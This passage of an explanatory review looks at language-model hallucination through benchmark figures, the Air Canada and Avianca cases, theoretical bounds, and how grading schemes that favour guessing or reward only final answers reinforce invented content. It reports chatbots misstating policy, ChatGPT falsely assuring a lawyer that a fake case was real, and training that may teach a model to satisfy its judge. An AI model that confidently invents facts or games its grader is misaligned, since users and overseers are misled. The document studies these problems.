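"Wrong" also includes errors in references to real papers. The judge rejected a reference to a 1992 physics-education paper because the reply gave the last page as 644 instead of 645. The share of invented references is therefore at most the figure in the first column, if the judge missed none.

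For a lawyer or a doctor, misused references are probably more troublesome than invented ones. A quick search usually shows that a case or paper doesn't exist, but somebody has to read a real judgment to find that it doesn't contain what the assistant attributes to it.

In law, research and medicine, the failure rate rose over the three replies. It fell in programming, where the user's requests tended to narrow from building a program to fixing one function. In the research conversations, the models later repeated some of the wrong references from their first reply. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (20%), and Opus repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

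The developers also asked 350 short questions, some about papers and artworks they had made up and others about real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models declined to answer more often when the item was made up and gave wrong answers more often when it was real but obscure. If this carries over to law, assistants may be more likely to give a wrong answer about a little-known local rule than about a statute that doesn't exist.

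### Commercial legal research tools

Legal research tools can search large collections of cases and statutes, so they might be expected to do much better than general assistants. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hallucination-Free?* with over 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or cited a source that didn't support it. They classed refusals, and correct answers without a proper citation, as "incomplete".

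LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on about 33%. GPT-4, answering without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%, more than any of the three legal tools.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both had hallucination rates of 17%, but Lexis+ AI was more useful. It answered 65% of the questions accurately, whereas more than 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete.

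Those tests date from 2024, and the vendors have changed their products since. The February 2026 benchmark has newer figures for law, where about a third of cited claims failed for both models that had web search. But it tested general assistants and counted claims instead of answers, so it can't show whether the commercial tools have improved.

### Consumer-law chatbots in India

Smaller models are cheaper to run, and many companies build chatbots on them. In *HalluDetect*, Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise Indian consumers on complaints against banks, telephone companies, hospitals and other businesses. The chatbots used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and retrieved the four most relevant passages from a legal collection for each message.

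Their detector first retrieves twice as many passages as the chatbot had, summarises the earlier conversation, and asks a language model to list every suspicious statement and give a reason for each. A second prompt rates each item's severity from 1 to 5 and drops anything below 4. The detector then collects the remaining items from all the turns.

In one conversation about consumer courts in the state of Tripura, the first stage flagged the name and location of the state commission, two phone numbers, and a closing invitation to ask more questions. The second stage kept the commission details, with a score of 4, and the phone numbers, with a score of 5, but the invitation scored 1 and was removed.

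To test the detector, legal experts held 115 conversations with the basic chatbot. Human reviewers then marked each of the detector's flags as right or wrong and added any hallucinations it had missed. With GPT-4o mini as its language model, the detector found 94% of the hallucinations, but only 54% of its flags were right (F1 of 69%). Two older detectors found slightly more, 97% and 98%, but only 31% and 28% of their flags were right, partly because they flagged polite phrases and questions. The 94% may be too high, since the reviewers started from the detector's output and could have overlooked the same errors it did.

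Some false alarms occurred because the detector didn't see all the information the chatbot had drawn on. In one case, a user gave an email address during the chat, the chatbot copied it into a draft notice, and the detector flagged it because it wasn't in the legal collection.

Anaokar and colleagues then compared five chatbot designs. A language model played the consumer in 30 conversations with each design, and the detector counted the errors.

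| Design | Flags per turn | Conversations with a flag | Text in flagged passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic retrieval | 0.82 | 60% | 6.2% |
| Added instruction to stay within the retrieved text | 0.77 | 63% | 6.0% |
| Added step that revises the reply | 0.45 | 57% | 4.4% |
| Added step that checks each claim | 0.59 | 50% | 4.1% |
| Work divided among four roles, such as paralegal and lawyer | 0.42 | 47% | 3.9% |

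The last design had the lowest rate on all three measures, and Anaokar and colleagues call it the most effective. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests, because the whole-conversation rates of 60% and 47% are 18 and 14 out of 30, and chance could easily produce that difference.

The drop in flags per turn, from 0.82 to 0.42, is larger, but flags are not confirmed errors. If 46% of the basic chatbot's flags are false, as in the first test, it has about 0.37 false flags and 0.44 real errors per turn. The share of false flags for the last design is unknown. If false flags fell in proportion, the real error rate also halved. If they stayed at 0.37 per turn, the last design makes only 0.05 real errors per turn. But if its wording drew no false flags, it makes 0.42, hardly fewer than the basic chatbot. Having people check a small sample of its conversations would settle this.

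### Customer service

The 2025 customer-service benchmark from Gao and colleagues gives separate rates for its hallucination set, which includes answers to the wrong question, and its business-risk set. Of the 1,000 business-risk examples, 618 concern replies that wrongly accept liability on the platform's behalf.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Business-risk rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16.5% | 40.6% |
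| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 26.1% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.5% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 34.0% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.7% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.3% | 49.1% |

The model with the lowest hallucination rate doesn't have the lowest risk rate. On these sets, a shop that chose GPT-5.2 over Gemini 3 Pro would get slightly fewer invented claims but more unwise admissions.

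The hallucination rates come from a model judge, which matched human labels 82.6% of the time in a separate check. Its 17.4% error rate in that check is higher than the 16.5% of GPT-5.2's replies that it flagged, so GPT-5.2's true hallucination rate could be well above or below 16.5%.

Gao and colleagues also trained their own customer-service models, and the intermediate results show that a model's quality score can improve while its hallucination rate gets worse. They first trained a commercial model on reasoning and replies modelled on those of expert staff. Its score for dialogue quality rose from 3.28 to 3.81 out of 5, and its business-risk rate fell from 31.1% to 11.1%. Over the same steps, its hallucination rate rose from 23.7% to 43.9%.

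The final version was trained with a direct penalty for hallucination, and its hallucination rate was 19.7%. The penalty used the same detection method as the benchmark, so some of the improvement may come from learning what the judge tends to accept. Even so, GPT-5.2 had a lower rate without any of this training.

### Voice agents that complete the task but fail the call

A customer may get the right refund or flight and still hear a false statement about the policy. EVA-Bench, the test of voice agents, can catch this because an agent passes a call on accuracy only if the database ends up exactly as it should, the agent stays sufficiently faithful to its instructions, policies and tool results, and it says names, codes and amounts correctly. Bogavelli and colleagues give the example of an agent that completes the task but misrepresents fees.

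They ran 12 systems through 213 scenarios, five times each, with software playing the caller. A call can pass only if the agent completes the task, so the completion rate minus the pass rate is the share of calls in which the agent completed the task but something else went wrong. Here are five of the systems, each named after the model that produced its replies.

| Model | Task completed | All three conditions met | Task completed, call failed |
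|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 73.9% | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, in a chain with separate speech software | 73.6% | 49.0% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.9% | 50.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| GPT-Realtime-mini | 34.5% | 16.3% | 18.2% |

GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed more tasks than GPT-5.4 but passed slightly fewer calls. More than a third of the tasks it completed had a serious fault. Across all 12 systems, the share of completed tasks with a serious fault ranged from 17% for GPT-5.4 to 55% for GPT-5.4-mini.

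For GPT-Realtime-1.5, most of these faults must concern faithfulness rather than pronunciation. Its average score for speaking correctly was 0.996, and a call fails on that measure only if it scores below 0.95, so at most 8% of its calls can have failed on it. In at least 19% of all calls, then, the agent completed the task but failed on faithfulness. Some of those failures will be actions that broke a rule, such as skipping a required confirmation, so the share with an invented policy is smaller and unknown.

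GPT-5.4 passed at least one of five attempts in 81% of the scenarios, but Bogavelli and colleagues put its average chance of passing all five at 22%. A company that tested each scenario only once before launch could easily miss an error that some callers would later hear.

### Two cases that reached a court or tribunal

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) arose from a chatbot's misstatement of airline policy. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date his ticket was issued, even if he had already travelled. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which said that the airline did not give the reduction after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards, but Air Canada refused.

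Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and that he could have read the correct policy on a linked page. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

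In the terms used for dialogue models, the chatbot contradicted the source, and a checker with access to the bereavement page could have caught the error. It is less certain that a neural model wrote the sentence, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The ruling didn't depend on that and would apply equally to a sentence an employee had typed into the website.

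In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a case in a federal court in New York, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline filed a brief that relied on several nonexistent judicial decisions supplied by ChatGPT. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of a federal appeals court. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether that case was real, he got the reply that it was and that he could find it in Westlaw and LexisNexis.

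The court fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. It also ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. The judge faulted the lawyers for not checking the cases and for standing by them after the other side and the court questioned whether they existed, but did not object to the use of an AI tool as such.

The airline paid for its chatbot's false statement because it had put the chatbot in front of its customers. In the other case, the lawyers paid because they had a professional duty to check what they filed, and nobody sued the company that made ChatGPT. Neither case helps much in estimating how often such errors occur, because most people who receive a wrong answer never notice it or don't think it worth a lawsuit.

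### Why the rates don't compare

GPT-5.2 has a hallucination rate of 16.5% in the customer-service benchmark and between 38% and 59%, depending on its settings, in the benchmark that requires citations. The two benchmarks measure different things, so these rates don't show how much more reliable the model is at one task than the other.

They count different units, to begin with, and a rate of 30% per claim says little about whole replies. Suppose each reply has five claims. If the errors all fall in the same few replies, only 30% of the replies contain one, but if each claim fails independently, the share is

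$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^5 = 83\%$$

Even the 30.2% average for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search combines three rates per claim with one rate per reply, for programming.

Evaluations also differ in the source they check replies against. The detector for the Indian chatbots flagged the two phone numbers because they weren't in the retrieved passages, but a judge that could search the web might have found them correct. In EVA-Bench, the source depends on how a system is built. Some systems convert the caller's speech to text before a language model reads it, and the judge compares their replies with that text. If the transcription gets a booking code wrong, a reply with the wrong code is still faithful to what the model received. Systems that process the audio directly have no such text, so the judge compares their replies with what the caller meant to say, and the same error can count against them.

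None of these tests uses a random sample of ordinary conversations. Gao and colleagues built their two sets around known failures, and the legal experts in the Indian study wrote their questions to target fine points of consumer law. A chatbot that mostly answers questions about opening hours would surely invent things less often in daily use, but a company would have to check a sample of its own conversations to find out how much less often.

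Refusals can change a rate even when the questions and answers stay the same. Suppose an assistant answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20. There are at least three ways to state its hallucination rate:

| Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 20% |
| Wrong answers out of questions it tried to answer | 25% |
| Wrong answers out of questions it didn't get right | 50% |

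Magesh and colleagues use the first calculation. AA-Omniscience, a test with 6,000 expert-level questions on law, health, business and other subjects, uses the third, which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. On 100 questions, an assistant that gets 98 right and 2 wrong has a rate of 100%, while one that gets 10 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 80 has a rate of 11%. Most customers would prefer the first assistant, even though the second is better at recognising what it doesn't know.

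## Why models add what the source does not contain

The assistants in these tests made unsupported claims even when they could search the web or had the shop's policies in their input. One cause is that the conversations models learn from already contain such claims. Pretraining also favours plausible guesses over admissions of ignorance, and later training often makes this worse by rewarding a confident answer more than an honest "I don't know". When a model writes a reply, associations from training can also outweigh the source text.

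### Human replies that go beyond their source

Researchers often collect training conversations by paying workers to chat about a passage they've been given. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) checked how closely the workers kept to the passage in three such English datasets. Two linguists labelled random samples of the human replies, including 200 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of replies that the passage didn't fully support.

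| Dataset | Wholly unsupported | Partly unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 19.7 | 42.3 | 62.0 |
| CMU-DoG | 61.4 | 5.1 | 66.5 |
| TopicalChat | 46.8 | 17.1 | 63.9 |

Four non-expert raters then labelled another 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and found unsupported content in 74.4%. They agreed with each other less than the linguists did (a kappa of 0.75 against 0.89), so the linguists' lower figure is probably more accurate, but both figures are well over half.

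These totals include opinions and personal stories. A worker who writes "I love that film" has gone beyond the passage, although nobody would expect a passage to support the remark. Such remarks made up 51% of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56% in CMU-DoG and 62% in TopicalChat. If those shares apply equally to wholly and partly unsupported replies, only about 25% to 30% of all human replies contained some other kind of unsupported content, such as an extra fact. That is still far too high for data meant to teach a model to keep to a shop's records.

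### How a model learns the habit and exceeds it

Likelihood training teaches a model to go beyond its source about as often as people did. Suppose that 62% of the human replies to a certain kind of message add something unsupported, and let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to adding something. The part of the average loss that depends on this choice is

$$-0.62 \log q - 0.38 \log (1 - q)$$

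The loss is lowest where $0.62/q = 0.38/(1-q)$, which gives $q = 0.62$. A model that kept strictly to the source would have a higher loss, because it would give a very low probability to most of the replies in its training data.

This explains why a model would produce unsupported content as often as its training data does, but some models produce it more often. Dziri and colleagues trained three models on each dataset, and the same linguists labelled 200 replies from each. GPT-2 received the passage and the conversation as one text, while DoHA attends to them separately. CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with control tokens added to its input to steer it towards objective, supported replies. The figures are again percentages of replies with unsupported content.

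| Writer | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

With samples of about 200, a difference of less than about 9 points could easily be due to chance. By that standard, GPT-2 clearly exceeded the human rate on all three datasets, DoHA did so only on TopicalChat, and CTRL did so on none.

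GPT-2's replies also differed from people's in how they were unsupported. On Wizard of Wikipedia, people usually mixed something from the passage with something of their own, and only 19.7% of their replies were wholly unsupported, compared with 66.0% of GPT-2's.

Although CTRL had a low rate of unsupported content on Wizard of Wikipedia, the linguists classed 42% of its replies there as supported but uncooperative, compared with 8.5% of the human replies. Most of CTRL's uncooperative replies copied large chunks of the passage without fitting them to the conversation.

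Dziri and colleagues suggest several reasons why models exceed their data, but didn't test them. Errors may build up as a model continues from its own earlier words. The model may also pick up habits from pretraining on internet text. Random sampling may contribute too, since it sometimes misses a correct word even when that word has the highest probability. The Neural Path Hunter results fit this last explanation, since random sampling produced many more hallucinated replies there.

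A model may also learn the form of what people add without the knowledge behind it. A worker who mentions a second film by the same actor has probably seen it or looked it up. A model trained on many such replies can learn that a second title belongs at that point in the sentence, and it will then produce one whether or not it has stored the right title.

### Errors that perfect training data would not prevent

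Cleaner conversations help, but they can't remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining would lead a model to generate errors even if all its training data were true. Their proof compares writing a valid text with the easier task of deciding whether a given text is valid.

The plausible texts that a model might write consist of a set $V$ of valid texts and a set $E$ of errors, with sizes $|V|$ and $|E|$. All training texts come from $V$. The error rate, $\text{err}$, is the probability that the model writes a text from $E$.

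For the easier task, half of the test texts come from the same distribution as the training data and half are errors picked at random. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and as an error otherwise. The share of texts that this rule gets wrong is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The result is

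$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures how well calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the rule can go wrong. The first is accepting an error. Each error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes an accepted error with a probability of more than $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much. The second is rejecting valid texts. A well-calibrated model gives the rejected texts, taken together, about as much probability as they have in the training distribution. Each rejected text gets at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, and the rest must fall on errors.

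A birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has no information about when someone was born, must name a date, and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. Since 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the rule rejects every date. It therefore misclassifies the valid date but none of the errors, which makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ equal to 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The bound is then $1 - 1/364$, or 99.725%, and the true error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

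A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and the $\delta$ term in the bound accounts for this. If the training text nearly always gives a date, such a model puts all its probability on an answer that rarely occurs there, so $\delta$ is close to 1 and the bound is uninformative. Pretraining tends to push $\delta$ towards zero, because if the texts above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the loss.

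Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for models that fit the distribution of their training text, whereas other researchers have argued that it is inevitable for all language models. A program that used a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and returned "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate. It would be a poor assistant, but it shows that the errors come from a choice of objective.

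### Facts that appear only once

The general bound doesn't say which subjects will cause trouble. A second theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, where knowing a thousand of them doesn't help with the next. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the version published in *Nature*. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, and let $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, be the number of questions that have an answer in the data exactly once, divided by $N$. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

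$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$.

In their example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, so a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The 20% is the limit for very large datasets. With 364 wrong dates the second term is about 0.5 percentage points, and if $\delta$ is zero, the bound depends on $N$ as follows:

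| Training examples about birthdays | Third term | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

The theorem's bound applies even to a model that memorised every birthday in its data, so forgetting facts read only once does not explain it. The singleton rate matters because it estimates how many facts are missing from the data altogether, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the last 100 names on a list appeared there only once, about 20% of the next names will probably be new. The model has no information about those people, but a calibrated model still gives dates for them about as often as its training text would.

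This explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since every capital appears many times, but often invent the birthday of someone who had a single obituary. It explains invented references less well. Most books and papers appear in several places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that neural networks are simply bad at storing such details. They may be right, but then a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee that a model will be reliable on a subject.

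### When the answer is in the source

The theory explains much less when the right answer is in the source, as it often is in a court or a shop. The theorem about single facts assumes that the right answers are random and independent of each other and of the questions. This doesn't fit the Tarn 14 laptop, whose record gives the return period as 14 days. The general bound still holds, but a good classifier could check "14 days" and "30 days" against the record and would almost never confuse them. $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ would then be close to zero, and the bound would permit a model that makes no errors, so a reply of "30 days" is not statistically inevitable.

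Kalai and colleagues attribute such mistakes to poor models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word is in the question. The task is hard partly because the model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1.

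Their simplest example is a model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of". It therefore can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and must be wrong at least half the time. But a modern assistant can attend to the whole record, so "poor model" labels the laptop error more than it explains it.

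The theory fits better when the record lacks the answer. The laptop's record gives no refund time, and a shop's refund time is a rather arbitrary fact, so a pretrained model would probably guess. A correct guess would not be an error under the theory, but the claim would still be unsupported.

### Stored associations against the source

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* that words in the prompt have stored associations with possible continuations, and that a strong association with the wrong continuation can outweigh the words that point to the right one. This could explain why a model writes "30 days" when the record gives 14.

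In the main example, the model Olmo-7B continues a text about a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would fit, but the model tends to write "Elton John", who wasn't born there. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" makes the model even more likely to write "Elton John". He wrote songs for that film, so its title often occurs near his name, but the sentence gives no reason to think he is the singer.

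Sun and colleagues measure such associations between subsequences, which are words or tokens that appear in a given order, possibly with others in between. If $\tilde{s}$ is a subsequence of the input and $\tilde{o}$ a subsequence of the output, their association is

$$\Psi(\tilde{o}, \tilde{s}) = \log \frac{P(\tilde{o} \text{ in output} \mid \tilde{s} \text{ in input})}{P(\tilde{o} \text{ in output})}$$

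For example, if "30 days" appears in 2% of all replies but in 40% of replies to messages that contain "return … laptop", the ratio is 20 and $\Psi$ is about 3.0, using natural logarithms. A value of 0 means the input words don't change how often the phrase appears.

If the subsequences act independently, their associations add up:

$$\log P(\tilde{o} \text{ in output} \mid \text{input}) = \sum_{\tilde{s}} \Psi(\tilde{o}, \tilde{s}) + \log P(\tilde{o} \text{ in output})$$

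The sum runs over all the subsequences of the input. Suppose that "14 days" and "30 days" are equally common overall. The customer's words about returning a laptop have an association of 3.0 with "30 days" and 1.0 with "14 days", and the entry in the record adds 1.5 to "14 days". The totals are 3.0 and 2.5, so the model is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6, times as likely to write "30 days", although the right answer is in its input. If the record's entry added 4.0 instead, the model would be about 7 times as likely to write "14 days". (All these numbers are invented, and words in real sentences are far from independent. Sun and colleagues offer the sum as an intuition and not as a proof about real prompts.)

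The theory also suggests why the wrong association is often the stronger one. In a simplified transformer, the training update for an association is larger when its subsequence appears more often in the training data. Common patterns, such as a 30-day return period, get many more strong updates than rare ones.

To test the idea, Sun and colleagues collected wrong outputs from Llama-70B and Olmo-7B on prompts about software packages, scientific references, biographies and similar subjects. For each error, they made 512 variants of the prompt by replacing tokens with similar ones, and searched for the subsequence that best predicted the same error. They then kept only that subsequence, which was half the length of the original prompt, and filled the gaps with random tokens or with text from other language models.

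The same error came back 46.5% of the time for Llama-70B and 42.5% for Olmo-7B. When older methods chose which half of the prompt to keep, the best of them brought the error back 19.8% and 27.5% of the time, respectively. For Llama-70B, the rate ranged by subject from 19% for questions with a false premise to 87% for one set of questions about numbers.

When GPT-4o was asked to summarise a paper from a link, it described a different and much more famous paper about a training method called Adam. It still named the Adam paper when Sun and colleagues surrounded parts of the link with nonsense, or with a story about a cat jumping over the moon.

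The training data of Olmo-7B is public, so Sun and colleagues could also count how often each wrong output occurred in documents that contained its trigger. These frequencies correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the trigger brought back the error. This is good evidence that the associations come from the training text, though nobody retrained the model on altered text to confirm it.

Most of these prompts asked for facts from memory, without a document that gave the right answer. The experiments therefore show that a few words can trigger a particular error, but not how often they do so when a shop's record clearly states the right answer. They also changed the prompts and not the model's internal activity, so they can't show where in the network the wrong association overrides the right one. Given a record with three short entries, a 2026 model will probably use the right one nearly every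 time. The risk seems greater when the relevant line is one of hundreds in a policy and differs from what most shops do.

Although stored associations can lead a model to add unsupported content, the model needs them to understand the source at all. They can also supply a right answer when retrieval fails.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

After pretraining, developers could in principle train a model to admit when neither its source nor its memory contains the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

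Suppose a customer asks how long a refund takes, the record doesn't include the answer, and the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and admitting ignorance earns 0. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a better expected score than answering "I don't know".

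A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a guess has a probability $c$ of being right and a wrong answer costs $L$ points, the expected score is

$$c - (1 - c)L$$

The expected score of an answer is greater than 0, the score for declining, only if $c > L/(1+L)$. The table gives this expected score for several values of $c$ and $L$.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
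|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Answer only if the chance is above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Changing the scoring rule can reverse the ranking of real models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined 52%. The older model is slightly better by accuracy alone, but if each wrong answer loses one point, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

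Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". They propose adding a penalty for wrong answers to existing benchmarks, as many school exams already do, and stating it in each question so that the model can take it into account.

In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and declines if its two answers disagree. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the scores they report with and without a penalty of 1.

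| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check cut wrong answers by a third for Claude Opus 4.5 and by about two thirds for the other models. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the check improved every score.

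Stating the penalty in the question also helped. Without the check, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 when the penalty was 1. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Telling a model to answer only when confident evidently does not guarantee that it will do so.

These results show that common scoring favours guessing and that models guess too much, but not how much of the guessing comes from the scoring, because nobody trained two otherwise identical models under the two schemes. The customer-service study gives some indirect evidence that scoring contributes, since the final model hallucinated much less often after training with a direct penalty for hallucination.

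*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that rewards aren't the cause, arguing that a transformer must always generate a continuation, so what looks like guessing is all it can do. The network does always assign a probability to some next token, but "I don't know" is also a continuation, and GPT-5-thinking-mini gave a reply of this kind to about half of the SimpleQA questions. When Kalai and colleagues told a similar model, GPT-5-mini, that only right answers counted, the share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. The objection is more persuasive about pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues don't blame rewards at that stage either.

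### Graders who prefer fuller answers

People or other models usually rate a shop's chatbot on its whole reply, rarely on a test with one right answer per question, and they tend to prefer a full answer to a cautious one. WildBench, one of the ten benchmarks, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations, but only 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that an honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. They also note that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

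Human raters have a similar bias. In experiments by Hosking and colleagues, raters penalized refusals more than factual errors and missed most errors in assertive texts. Training a model on such ratings will probably reward it for adding plausible details.

Missed errors can cancel the effect of a penalty. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a detail that seems right and takes off 3 points for one it recognises as wrong. A model could add a detail that has a 30% chance of being right. If the grader catches every error, the detail has an expected score of −1.8, as in the table above. If it catches only one wrong detail in ten, it catches an error 7% of the time and gives a point the other 93%, so the expected score is

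$$0.93 \times 1 - 0.07 \times 3 = 0.72$$

A detail that is probably wrong is then well worth adding. To discourage unsupported details, a developer needs graders who check them. Raising the penalty instead would work only if the penalty were very large, more than about 13 points in this example.

Gao and colleagues found that training a model on expert-style replies raised both its quality score and its hallucination rate. The training may have taught the model to sound like an expert without giving it the expert's records.

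### Right answers from unsupported steps

Grading can also go wrong when the final answer is correct and the source supports it, because developers often reward reasoning models only for the final answer. Suppose a customer asks whether they can return a Tarn 14 on day 12. The model reasons that shops allow returns for 30 days, so the answer is yes. The record allows 14 days, so the answer is right, and training raises the probability of everything the model wrote, including the invented 30 days. If the next customer asks about day 20, the same reasoning gives a wrong answer.

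*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied unsupported content in small models that answer questions about a given text. A larger language model judged whether the text supported each answer and each sentence of the reasoning. On questions about news articles, the text supported 67.4% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, but it supported every sentence in only 6% of the model's reasoning texts. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 92% and 28%.

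The lower figures are partly a result of counting whole texts. When Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly, about 8% of its reasoning sentences were unsupported. If each sentence independently had that chance of being unsupported, only about 27% of 15-sentence texts would be fully supported. Some of the flagged sentences were also irrelevant to the answer. When only the key steps were counted, 39% of the DeepSeek model's reasoning texts and 53% of the Qwen model's were fully supported.

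To test whether these hidden errors do harm, Nie and colleagues took cases with a correct answer but an unsupported step, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions that depended on that step. The DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59% of them and the Qwen model to 49%. However, for each case the team tried five questions five times each and kept the one that caused the most errors. The results therefore show that an unsupported step can cause a later error, but they don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use.

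They then trained three small models with a reward for correct final answers only. In the DeepSeek model, the share of supported answers rose during training while the share of fully supported reasoning fell, as one would expect if training reinforced unsupported steps along with right answers. The table compares this reward with their own method, which also considers the reasoning. Results are averages over five question sets, and accuracy measures word overlap with the correct answer.

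| Model | Measure | Before training | Answer-only reward | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supported answers | 66.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| | Accuracy | 44.9 | 38.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Supported answers | 81.3% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| | Accuracy | 60.2 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Supported answers | 90.1% | 81.8% | 91.5% |
| | Accuracy | 69.3 | 69.9 | 73.7 |

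The answer-only reward had no consistent effect on whether the final answers were supported. Support improved for the DeepSeek model, changed little for the smaller Qwen model, and fell by about 8 points for the larger Qwen model, whose accuracy hardly changed. That drop is the most worrying result for a shop, because a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed it.

Nie and colleagues' method rewards supported sentences. It also cuts the reasoning off at the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from the text before it, so that training can compare the two versions. The method did better on every measure, but the reward was not enough on its own. Without the cutting step, only 67.2% of the DeepSeek model's answers were supported, about 10 points fewer than with the answer-only reward.

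## Why longer replies fail more often

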